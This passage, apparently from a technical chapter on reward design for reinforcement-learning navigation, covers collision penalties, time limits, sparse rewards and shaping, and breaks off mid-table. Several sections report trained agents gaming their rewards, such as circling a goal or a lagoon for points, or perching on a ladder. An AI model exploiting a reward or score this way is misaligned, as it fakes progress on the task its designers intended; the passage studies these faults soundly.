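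The distinction matters because many programs update their value estimates after each step, moving the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. There is no future value to add after an arrival or a crash, but there is after a time-out, because the robot would have continued without the time limit. A program that treats a time-out as a real ending counts that future value as zero. With a step cost, this makes the estimate too high, because a robot stuck in a corner appears to stop losing reward when the time runs out.

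Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. They trained three versions of the same program:

- One treated the time-out as an ending but had no information about the time left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
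- One also had the remaining time as an input. It learned to go to a goal within reach and otherwise to stay put.
- One added the estimated future value at the time-out. It headed for the goal worth 50, as a robot with no deadline should.

The right version depends on whether the deadline is part of the task. Often the designer sets one only to give the robot many fresh starts, and then the third version is correct. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot that trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the deadline is part of the task, the robot needs the remaining time as an input. When trained with this input, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall over, because nothing after the deadline affected its return.

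A deadline can also make risks worthwhile without any step cost. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tests, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. At each step, the car has a 50% chance of advancing one place if it stays in the queue. If it tries to overtake, it has an 80% chance of advancing and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, a car that never overtakes is sure to arrive, while one that always overtakes arrives 35% of the time. With nine steps left, their chances of arriving are 0.2% and 13%, respectively. The program that had the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left.

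Some designers add a separate penalty for failing to finish. Kwiatkowski and colleagues needed one because their reward penalised energy use. Even without discounting, walking to the goal uses less energy than standing still until the time limit only if the walk takes less than half the limit. Their limit was 20 seconds, so at the ideal speed of 1.33 metres per second, walking to a goal more than about 13 metres away uses more energy than standing still. Longer episodes would have fixed this but slowed training.

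They tried two penalties, both based on the distance left at the time-out. The first was the energy needed to walk that distance in a straight line at the ideal speed. When this penalty replaced the goal and progress rewards, pedestrians learned to creep towards their goals and accept the penalty at the end. The penalty was small because it assumed a clear path and because, with γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away is discounted to 13% of its size. The second penalty used the pedestrian's own average speed, so creeping made it larger. It worked better, although fewer pedestrians reached their goals than with a progress reward.

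### The collision penalty as an exchange rate

Let P be the penalty for a collision that ends the episode. A robot can stay where it is for a return of 0, or it can set off, in which case it arrives with probability q and collides otherwise. Ignoring the step cost, setting off returns qR − (1 − q)P on average. This is above zero if

q > P/(R + P)

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, train a robot to move among people. It receives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. There is no step cost, so standing still returns 0 as long as nobody comes too close. The paper does not calculate the chance of success above which the robot should set off rather than stay put, but we can do so from these numbers if we ignore discounting and the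 small terms for progress and rotation. When the risk is hitting a person, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the robot should set off even if it expected to hit somebody on 60% of its trips. When the risk is hitting an obstacle, the threshold is about 5%.

Even so, three versions of the trained robot hit people in at most 0.3% of episodes in the main simulated tests. A robot can usually avoid a person by slowing down or going round, and if that loses little reward, even a small collision penalty makes it worthwhile. The simulated people could also see the robot and avoid it. The size of P matters more when the robot can avoid a collision only by giving up the trip, for example if the only way to the goal leads through a packed doorway.

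A step cost lowers the threshold, because the robot also loses reward while it stays put. If a trip takes T steps on average and standing still lasts until a limit of N steps, the condition becomes

q > (P − c(N − T))/(R + P)

With Shen and colleagues' goal reward of 10, collision penalty of 20 and step cost of 0.025, the threshold is two thirds if the trip takes as long as waiting for the time limit. If the trip is 400 steps shorter, the threshold falls to one third.

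Realistic safety standards require far larger penalties. Suppose people would rather have no robot than one that crashes more than once in 100,000 trips. Then P/(R + P) must be 0.99999, so P must be 99,999 times R.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of reasoning to examine published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: a successful one, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

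Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

For all nine, Knox and colleagues then asked how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. They looked for the probability of success p at which

return when parked = p × return of a success + (1 − p) × return of a crash

If the parked car's return is 0, the threshold p is P/(R + P). They converted this threshold into distance driven per collision to compare it with human drivers. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the crashed trip adds half a trip's distance. A threshold of one third, as in Van Der Meer and colleagues' reward, corresponds to one collision per trip length driven.

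Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The comparison is rough, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The teenagers' crash rate is based on police-reported collisions and an estimate that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. One of the nine reward functions was also for a racing game, to which real-world safety standards do not apply.

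These comparisons are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly included hints, and 2 more arguably did |
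| Order of preference | Does the reward rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Does the reward accept more risk than people would? | 9 of 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour seen in trained cars? | Nothing catastrophic, but a racing car kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
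| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; collision penalties and repair costs can overlap |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until training worked? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward, discount factor, endings or step length? | 9 of 10 did not describe all of them thoroughly |

Trial and error may help to explain the low penalties. All eight teams wrote a reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, and then changed the weights or terms until it drove acceptably. This favours penalties that suit a partly trained car. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the car with the final reward for longer than they did while choosing it, so they may have chosen that reward without seeing the behaviour it eventually produces.

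A low collision penalty can be justified. If the penalty is too high, a learning car may correctly find that it does not yet drive well enough to set off, so it stays parked and never improves. By the formula above, a beginner that succeeds on 10% of its trips should set off only if P is below R/9. That is about 900,000 times smaller than the penalty needed to hold a car to one crash in 100,000 trips, so no single P suits both the beginner and the finished car.

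Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but argue that the true reward function should include a realistic penalty from the start, however well the car currently drives, and that designers should solve the learning problem separately. Designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or temporarily use a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The paper proposes these methods but does not test them.

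Before reinforcement learning, Van Der Meer and colleagues train their robot for about ten minutes to copy an existing planner, so it can already move towards its goal. They still use a penalty of only 0.5 for hitting a person, in a basic reward taken from earlier work.

Knox and colleagues suggest finding a realistic penalty by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. Its 2020 figure was $11.6 million per death prevented. If a completed trip is worth $10, a fatal crash by this measure cancels out 1.16 million trips. Other outcomes are harder to price. Late braking, for example, may frighten a passenger even if the car was never in danger.

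### How large a penalty is enough

A designer who wants no avoidable crashes only needs to make the crash penalty large enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is always enough if the same action in the same state always has the same result, and if a crash happens within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. When the penalty is above the required threshold, the best policy avoids every avoidable crash and otherwise does the task as well as possible. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

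The threshold depends on how early a crash becomes unavoidable. A robot that is going too fast to brake is already bound to crash, but the penalty comes only on impact. If impact is 20 steps away, discounting reduces the penalty to 82% with γ = 0.99 and to 12% with γ = 0.9. The penalty therefore has to be almost seven times as large with γ = 0.9 to have the same effect.

Costs during normal operation also raise the minimum crash penalty. If the only reward is a positive one for success, and success is always possible without a crash, any penalty above zero is enough. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that has to stay within a range of heights. A penalty of 1 was enough when the only reward was for reaching a stable position, but the penalty had to be 136 when that reward was replaced by costs for moving fast and firing the thruster. A step cost has the same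 effect, because the crash penalty has to outweigh all the step costs that the robot would avoid by crashing.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues extend the idea to actions with uncertain results. Their formula for a sufficient penalty is

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × longest average time to an ending ÷ degree of control

The longest average time is the average time taken by the slowest policy that is sure to end. The degree of control lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In the paper's two-step example, the rewards range from −1 to 0, the longest average time is 2 and the degree of control is 1, which gives a penalty of 2. If the robot's actions make little difference to where it ends up, the formula gives an enormous penalty.

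The paper also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. If the goal is one step to the left and a trap one step to the right, a robot with a goal reward of 1 goes left even if the trap has no penalty. The formula gives a penalty that works for every set of task rewards in the range, and a particular task may need a much smaller one.

Large penalties slow down learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 for falling into lava, in a grid with a goal reward of 1 and a step cost of 0.1, training took longer with the large ones. They therefore have the learning program estimate the penalty during training, from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has encountered. They report that this method completed tasks more safely than several standard ones in simulated navigation among hazards.

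*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) deals with the original problem, that a crash stops the costs, by making the costs continue. A robot that crashes remains in the crashed state and loses a fixed amount at every step for ever. If an unsafe action leads to a crash within H steps, the loss per step has to exceed

(highest reward − lowest reward)/γᴴ − highest reward

For rewards between −0.01 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 20, this comes to about 0.23 per step, or 23 times the step cost. The robot can then never gain by crashing.

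### Limits on risk

Robots among people cannot avoid every risk, so a designer may want to keep the risk below a certain level. Massiani and colleagues show why a penalty does this poorly. In their example, a robot chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with a reward of 1, followed by a failure one step later. With γ = 0.1, a penalty of 10 for the failure exactly cancels the reward. The designer accepts the risky action 10% of the time. But the best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same return, so 10% is no better than any other rate. Likewise, a penalty of 99,999 times R determines when a robot should refuse to set off, but it does not hold the crash rate at one in 100,000.

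The usual alternative is a constrained formulation, in which the designer measures collisions separately from the reward and asks for the highest return among policies whose average collision cost stays below a limit. Many programs adjust a penalty during training, raising it while the robot exceeds the limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that the collision cost can be as hard to specify as a reward, and that researchers typically set the limit so high that violations remain common. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ordinary penalties did better than a well-known constrained method.

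*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes another approach, in which a violation reduces the weight of everything that comes later. The simulation continues, but the program multiplies all later rewards by

α = exp(−λ × size of the violation)

With λ = 0.7, a violation of size 1 halves the robot's expected future return. This discourages violations if that return is positive. If it consists mostly of step costs, the violation halves those too, so this simple form of the method could bring back the incentive to crash.

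A designer can also block dangerous actions directly. Van Der Meer and colleagues use the latest laser scan to restrict the robot's speed and turning so that its next position cannot overlap with anything the scan detected. They tested the restriction on a simpler network that converts laser scans straight into driving commands. Collisions with obstacles fell from 12.6% of episodes to 1.5%, while time-outs rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. The success rate rose from 86.3% to 92.9%. The restricted version also used a different method of choosing speeds, which may account for part of the change.

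The same tests included the dynamic window approach, an older planner that scores possible speeds on clearance and direction. It had no collisions, but it ran out of time in 32% of episodes.

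## Learning from a reward that rarely arrives

The goal reward makes driving to the destination the best policy, but a robot can learn from it only after reaching the destination at least once. A robot that starts with random movements in a large building may never get there. Researchers call such a reward, which is zero almost everywhere, a sparse reward.

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning programs, shows the problem clearly. For every action in every state, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the return that the robot can expect after taking that action. After each step, it updates the estimate for the action just taken:

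new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − old Q)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one step can move the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and there is no step cost. Until the robot first reaches the goal, the bracket contains 0 + γ × 0 − 0 on every step, so the estimate stays at zero and the robot keeps moving at random.

When the robot reaches the goal, only its last action gains a positive estimate. The action before that can gain one only on a later run, and so on back to the start. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, call the edge of the region with non-zero estimates the value front. They tracked it in an open grid of 120 × 120 cells, with the goal 40 moves from the start. Returning the robot to the start at random moments sped up learning, as long as it didn't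 happen too often. The robot reached the goal more often, and because the resets cut out long detours, each arrival also brought the front closer to the start. Resetting doesn't change the reward, so the best policy stays the same.

### Why a step cost helps

With a step cost of 0.01 and α = 0.5, trying an action for the first time lowers its estimate from 0 to −0.005. Untried actions stay at 0, so the robot prefers one of them the next time it is in that state. It therefore explores widely, even without any information about where the goal is.

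This works because zero is an optimistic starting estimate for a robot that loses reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, wandering for ever returns −1. If every estimate started below −1, trying an action for the first time would raise its estimate, and the robot would keep repeating the actions it had already tried. A robot with only a goal reward can explore just as systematically if its estimates start above zero and γ is below 1.

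*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons that compared the two kinds of reward. It covered Q-learning with starting estimates of zero, in tasks where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states when there is only a goal reward, whereas with only a step cost the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

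For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor 20 moves long, where one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. A robot that chooses at random has to pick the right action 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. With a step cost, the bound is a constant times 800 steps (2 × 20²).

Sowerby and colleagues tested the idea on a chain of 60 states. The robot starts at the left end, can move left or right, and has to reach the right end. They compared a reward of 1 at the goal, a cost of 1 per step, and both together, with γ = 0.95. The robot learned at similar speeds with the step cost alone and with both together, and more slowly with the goal reward alone.

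They also calculated the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap makes the right action easier to recognise when the value estimates are still rough.

| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.0024 |
| Step cost only | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

The gap is smallest at the start, 59 moves from the goal, where moving left wastes one step. With the goal reward, the wasted step reduces the return from 0.95⁵⁹ to 0.95⁶⁰, a difference of 0.0024. With the step cost, it adds one more cost at the end of the trip, which discounting reduces to 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485.

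The gap is 20 times as large partly because Sowerby and colleagues limit all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap as a step cost of 1. But the larger reward would not help the robot find the goal for the first time, since all its estimates would still be zero. The chain is also too easy to show exponential growth, because a robot moving at random reaches the far end after about 3,500 steps on average.

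Rewards with the same best policy can differ in how quickly a robot learns from them. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for Russell and Norvig's 4×3 grid. About 5,000 had the intended best policy, but learning speed varied widely among them. The researchers then wrote a program to search for a reward that has a large action gap and also works when the robot looks only a short way ahead. The search produced a step cost of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a trap penalty of 1. Over 100,000 steps, the robot's preferred action was the right one 88% of the time, compared with 84% under the usual values of 0.04, 1 and 1.

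Zhou and colleagues provide more recent evidence from MountainCar, a standard test in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must rock back and forth to build momentum. They extended the valley on the side away from the goal, which made the goal much harder to find by chance, and trained a neural network instead of a table of estimates. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, occasionally returning the car to the start helped it find the goal and learn faster. When the reward was −1 per step, returning the car made little difference, and doing so very often was slightly harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration is no longer the main bottleneck with a step cost, because every step provides a training signal. This evidence is indirect because the experiment tested how often to return the car under each reward and did not compare the two rewards directly.

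### Rewarding progress

A step cost can lead the robot to avoid what it has already tried, but it gives no information about the direction of the goal. A progress reward provides that information by rewarding the robot for getting closer. It is the most common kind of reward shaping in navigation. Shaping is also common in self-driving research, where 13 of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed clearly used it.

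Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used a progress reward in one of the best-known experiments in learned navigation. A simulated robot had to reach a point a given distance and direction away, in a building it had never seen, without a map. It could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the target. The reward was

reward at the end = 2.5 × SPL

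reward for every other step = reduction in distance to the goal − 0.01

The distance is the length of the shortest route around obstacles, which the simulator can calculate during training. SPL here is the score for a single episode. It equals the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's path, or 0 if the robot fails. The robot can score 1 only by making no wrong turns in a building it has never seen.

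The progress reward is the largest part of the return. Without discounting, a robot that takes a 10-metre route with 40 forward moves and 10 turns gains 10 for progress, loses 0.5 to the step cost and receives at most 2.5 at the end.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the robot for 2.5 billion steps, which they equate to 80 years of human experience, in under three days on 64 graphics processors. Their best robot had a depth camera and a sensor that gave its exact position and heading. It succeeded in 99.7% of episodes in validation buildings, with an SPL of 0.969, and in 98.0% of episodes in test buildings, with an SPL of 0.948. Earlier researchers had trained for 5 million steps and found that conventional mapping and planning worked better than learning, but by 75 million steps learning worked better.

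The robot needed exact position information. With only a colour camera, it had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. The 2020 Habitat Challenge removed the position sensor and added noise to the camera and the movements. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (Grande, Batra and Wijmans, 2021) reports that a baseline trained with the 2019 method succeeded in 0.3% of the challenge's test episodes. The leading entry at that time had an SPL of 0.525.

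Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved on to harder versions of the task. Liang and colleagues' four-legged robot completed 79.2% of chains of five goals when the goals were up to 15 metres apart, which works out at about 95% per goal. It completed 64.6% of the chains when the goals were up to 20 metres apart. In indoor and outdoor trials with a real robot, it succeeded in 31 of 36 trials (86.1%), compared with 27 of 36 (75%) for the best competing method. The robot still does not reliably perceive chairs and tables, and its map cannot represent overhangs.

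Sparse rewards remain a problem. In *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, Luo and Cai (2025) point out that methods that reward a robot for seeking out unfamiliar states often struggle in cluttered spaces, where narrow passages separate the robot from most of the map.

### Circling

A robot rewarded for progress can collect more reward by never reaching the goal. Suppose that four cells, A, B, C and D, form a square, with the goal next to C. The goal is 3 moves from A, 2 from B, 1 from C and 2 from D. If the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every move that brings it closer and no penalty for moving away, the robot can drive round the square indefinitely and collect 2 on each lap.

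| Move | Distance to the goal | Reward for approach only | With an equal charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C to D | 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 |
| D to A | 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 3 to 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the designer rewards moving toward the goal but doesn't penalize moving away, each lap yields a reward of 2. A step cost of 0.1 only reduces this to 1.6. With a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, moving from C to the goal returns 10.9, while circling forever from C returns about 39.5, so the best policy is to keep circling. If the penalty for moving away equals the reward for moving toward the goal, the two cancel over a lap, and the step cost makes the lap's total negative.

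*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to steer a simulated bicycle. The program was rewarded for moving closer to the goal, not for reaching it, and it learned to circle the goal.

A better-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on this score, which found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the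 aim of finishing the race.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a general way to add guidance without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which gives every state a number. A natural choice is minus the distance to the goal, so that the potential rises as the robot approaches. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

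γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential has to be zero in every state that ends the episode. An extra reward of this form doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chose.

The proof is a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the next. Suppose that a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the three extra rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

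γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Their sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), because the terms in between cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀ times the potential of the last state, minus Φ(s₀). If the episode has ended, the last state's potential is zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends, the sum still approaches −Φ(s₀), provided that γ is below 1, so that γᵀ shrinks to zero, and the potential is bounded. Every run from s₀ therefore gains the same amount, whatever the robot does, so the order of the policies by average return doesn't change.

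The usual progress reward is close to this form but differs in two ways. The first is how it treats failed episodes. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot that crashes 5 metres away goes from a potential of −5 to zero, so the theorem requires an extra reward of 5 for the crash. Designers understandably leave this out. Without it, and ignoring discounting, a robot that starts 10 metres away earns a total of 5 if it crashes halfway and 10 if it arrives. The progress reward therefore acts partly as an additional goal reward and makes a crash near the goal better than a crash near the start.

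The other difference is that the usual progress reward omits γ. Let d be the distance to the goal before a move and d′ the distance after it. The usual reward is d − d′, while the theorem requires d − γd′. The usual reward is therefore lower by (1 − γ)d′, which acts as a penalty on every step, proportional to the distance left. Wijmans and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so at 10 metres from the goal this penalty is 0.1 per step, ten times the explicit step cost.

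Another way to prevent circling, used by Liang and colleagues, is to reward the robot only when it gets closer to the goal than ever before. Going back and forth then earns nothing. In the four-cell example, the first lap from A earns 2 and later laps earn nothing. The robot can also back out of a dead end without a penalty for moving away from the goal.

The drawback is that this reward depends on history. Two robots can make the same move from the same place and receive different rewards because one has been closer to the goal before. The reward is therefore not Markov, though most learning programs assume it is. Luo and Cai make it Markov by including the robot's closest distance so far in the state. They measure distance along a network of planned routes that covers the whole space, so the robot gets no reward for pressing against a wall with the goal behind it. They give a fixed bonus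 for each new closest point, however large the improvement, so a route that passes many points of the network can collect more reward than one that passes few. The goal reward therefore has to be much larger than the bonus.

Even rewards that preserve the best policy can slow learning. On their 60-state chain, Sowerby and colleagues made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for ordinary states. The robot learned more slowly than it did without subgoals. It learned faster when subgoals nearer the goal had higher rewards. When every state had its own reward, one set of rewards worked much worse than another because its action gap was close to zero.

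### Smaller distortions

Shaping can also change a robot's behaviour in ways that are harder to notice than circling. Grande and colleagues found that their robots tended to stop at the edge of the success zone, a circle of radius 0.36 metres around the target. The success bonus was 2.5 anywhere in the zone. The robots still received a progress reward for moving further in, but apparently not enough to change this behaviour. Because the robots had to estimate their own position, one that aimed for the edge could easily stop just outside the zone.

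The researchers multiplied the bonus by e^((0.36 − distance)/0.36), where distance is measured in metres from the centre. This leaves the bonus at 2.5 at the edge and raises it to 6.8 at the centre.

| | Success before | Success after | SPL before | SPL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 74.95% | 75.05% | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Noisy camera and movements | 23.14% | 26.66% | 0.166 | 0.199 |

The success rate improved only in the setting with noise. The robots' average final distance from the target fell slightly in both settings, from 0.76 to 0.73 metres without noise and from 1.58 to 1.47 metres with it.

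A progress reward can also favour a slower route. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, studied robots that can steer while driving. Such a robot can often reach its goal sooner on a wide curve than on the shortest path, which may require it to stop and turn on the spot. SPL penalises the curve for its length, so they introduced a measure that compares the robot's time with the fastest possible time.

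Yokoyama and colleagues thought the progress reward made their robot drive slowly, because it encourages the robot to follow the shortest path. But without it, an untrained robot would rarely reach the goal and would learn to end the episode at once, by choosing to stop, to avoid the step cost. Other robots learn to crash for the same reason. They therefore started with the full progress reward and reduced it steadily to zero over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. By then the robot had learned to reach the goal, and it continued to do so with only a goal reward of 2.5 and a step cost of 0.01.

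For a robot with six combinations of speed and turning, the success rate rose from 93.2% to 98.8%, and the time score, on which 100 is the fastest possible, rose from 82 to 89. Even in episodes where every robot succeeded, the time score rose from 90.4 to 93.7. Results hardly changed for a robot that could only turn on the spot, as expected, since its shortest and fastest routes are much the same. In an apartment, a real robot that could steer while driving took a slightly longer path than one that had to stop to turn, but averaged 48 seconds instead of 74. Both had trained with the fading reward, so this test shows the benefit of steering while driving, not of removing the progress reward.

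The experiment doesn't separate two possible causes of this result. One is discounting, which makes the timing of progress matter and can change which route is best. Without discounting, the progress reward adds the same total to every route that reaches the goal, so it can't favour the shortest one. The progress reward may also have affected what the robot learned early in training.

Designers usually choose the weights of such terms by trial and error. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) describes AutoRL, a method that automates this search. AutoRL starts with a list of terms: a step cost, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning, the distance to the nearest obstacle and a goal reward. It trains robots with different sets of weights and keeps the set whose robot reaches the goal most often. It then searches for the best size of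 neural network in a similar way. The whole process trained 1,000 robots and took about 12 days. Researchers have since used language models to write whole reward functions.

In the training environment, the chosen robot scored 0.90 for reaching the goal, compared with 0.54 for one with hand-tuned weights. In three new buildings their success rates were much closer, at 89% and 86.5%. But the hand-tuned robot kept twirling, which lengthened its paths and hurt its performance when its sensors were noisy.

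AutoRL found strange weights. The goal reward is 16.081, and the penalty for a collision is only 0.120, about a quarter of the step cost of 0.446. The search scored robots only on whether they arrived, so a collision mattered only if it prevented arrival. At each step, the robot also gains 0.671 for each unit of distance to the nearest obstacle and loses 0.333 for each unit of distance to the goal. If these distances are in metres and have no upper limit, a robot that waits 1.5 metres from its goal and 2 metres from any obstacle gains about 0.4 per step, which adds up to the goal reward after eight seconds. The trained robots still drove to their goals, so the search may have found weights that work well for a fixed amount of training even though they don't make arriving the best policy. Knox and colleagues had the same concern about tuning by hand.

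### Means rewarded as ends

Progress, subgoals and clearance from obstacles are all means to an end. Marklund and colleagues show that a reward function that treats a means as valuable in itself can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even when the error is small and rewards the robot for being where a sensible person would want it to be.

Their example has three states, which a delivery robot can illustrate. The robot waits at a depot, where an order arrives with a probability of 1% per step. It then goes to a doorway (reward −1), delivers the package (reward 100), and returns to the depot. At every step it can stay where it is instead of moving on, except after a delivery. If it always moves on, it spends most of its time waiting, and its average reward is 0.97 per step. If it stays in the doorway forever, its average reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

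Now suppose the designer knows that every delivery goes through the doorway, and so gives the robot a reward of 2 for each step there instead of −1. Making deliveries then earns an average of 1 per step, while standing in the doorway earns 2, so the best policy is to stand in the doorway and never deliver. Any doorway reward above 0.99 has this effect, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for a delivery.

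Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about rewards that mix the true reward of each state with its value, which is the reward the robot can expect later from that state. No matter how small the share of value is, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst policy under the true reward if the delivery reward is large enough and orders are rare enough. But for any particular delivery reward and order rate, a small enough share of value is harmless.

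They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the robot cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the robot can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, in which the designer wants the highest average reward over an endless run. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments but have not proved it. They point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use a simple grid to show how such a reward could arise. People asked to compare two unfinished routes would probably choose the one that approaches the goal,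 although neither has earned any reward yet.

Ordinary navigation can meet both conditions. The robot can collect the goal reward only once, because reaching the goal ends the episode, but it can pass through or wait in a doorway as often as it likes. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem even if the designer uses the doorway's value as its potential. The robot gains that value when it enters the doorway and loses it when it turns back. If it stays, it gains nothing, or loses a little if rewards are discounted.

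## People in the robot's path

Under a goal reward and a step cost, a person standing in a doorway is an obstacle like any other. If squeezing past gets the robot to its goal two seconds sooner, its return goes up. But unlike a wall, a person can step aside, and the robot may startle, annoy or delay them. Social navigation is the research term for moving among people safely and in ways they find acceptable.

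Delay is the easiest of these effects to quantify. Suppose a delivery robot and five people reach a narrow door from opposite sides. If the robot goes first, it saves 4 seconds and each person loses 3. With a step cost of 0.01 and four steps per second, going first raises the robot's return by 0.16. The 15 seconds the people lose in total don't affect the return. A designer who valued everyone's time equally would also subtract 0.04 for each second a person loses, and going first would then lower the return by 0.44.

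Such a rule would be hard to apply on a real robot, because it depends on how soon each person would have got through the door without the robot there. A simulator can measure this by rerunning the scene without the robot. Designers have mostly used quantities a robot can measure on the spot, such as distance and speed.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that avoids people has to predict where they will be. In 2010, Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains that it arises when the planner predicts each person's path separately and each prediction becomes less certain the further ahead it extends. In a crowd, the regions where somebody might soon be cover every way forward. The planner then rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a long detour that may itself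 be dangerous.

Trautman argues that better prediction of people's movements, a remedy several research groups have tried, helps only in sparse crowds. Suppose three people walk side by side down a corridor, and the robot knows exactly where each will step. The gaps between them are too narrow for the robot. The three would make room for someone coming the other way, but the planner fixes their paths before it considers the robot's, so it finds no way through. In one cafeteria run, a robot swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall.

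Trautman's answer is to predict the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, describe a planner that starts with separate predictions for everyone, including the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

factor = 1 − α × e^(−distance/2h²)

Here h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the planner penalizes close encounters. The factor is near 1 when two paths are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they meet. Combinations in which somebody gives way therefore become more probable relative to those that end in a collision. The robot takes the first step of the most probable combination, observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation.

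In a made-up example with one person and one narrow gap, the robot goes ahead with probability 0.9 and the person keeps straight on with probability 0.8, each taken separately. The factor is 0.01 if both happen and 1 otherwise.

| Robot | Person | Probability × factor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
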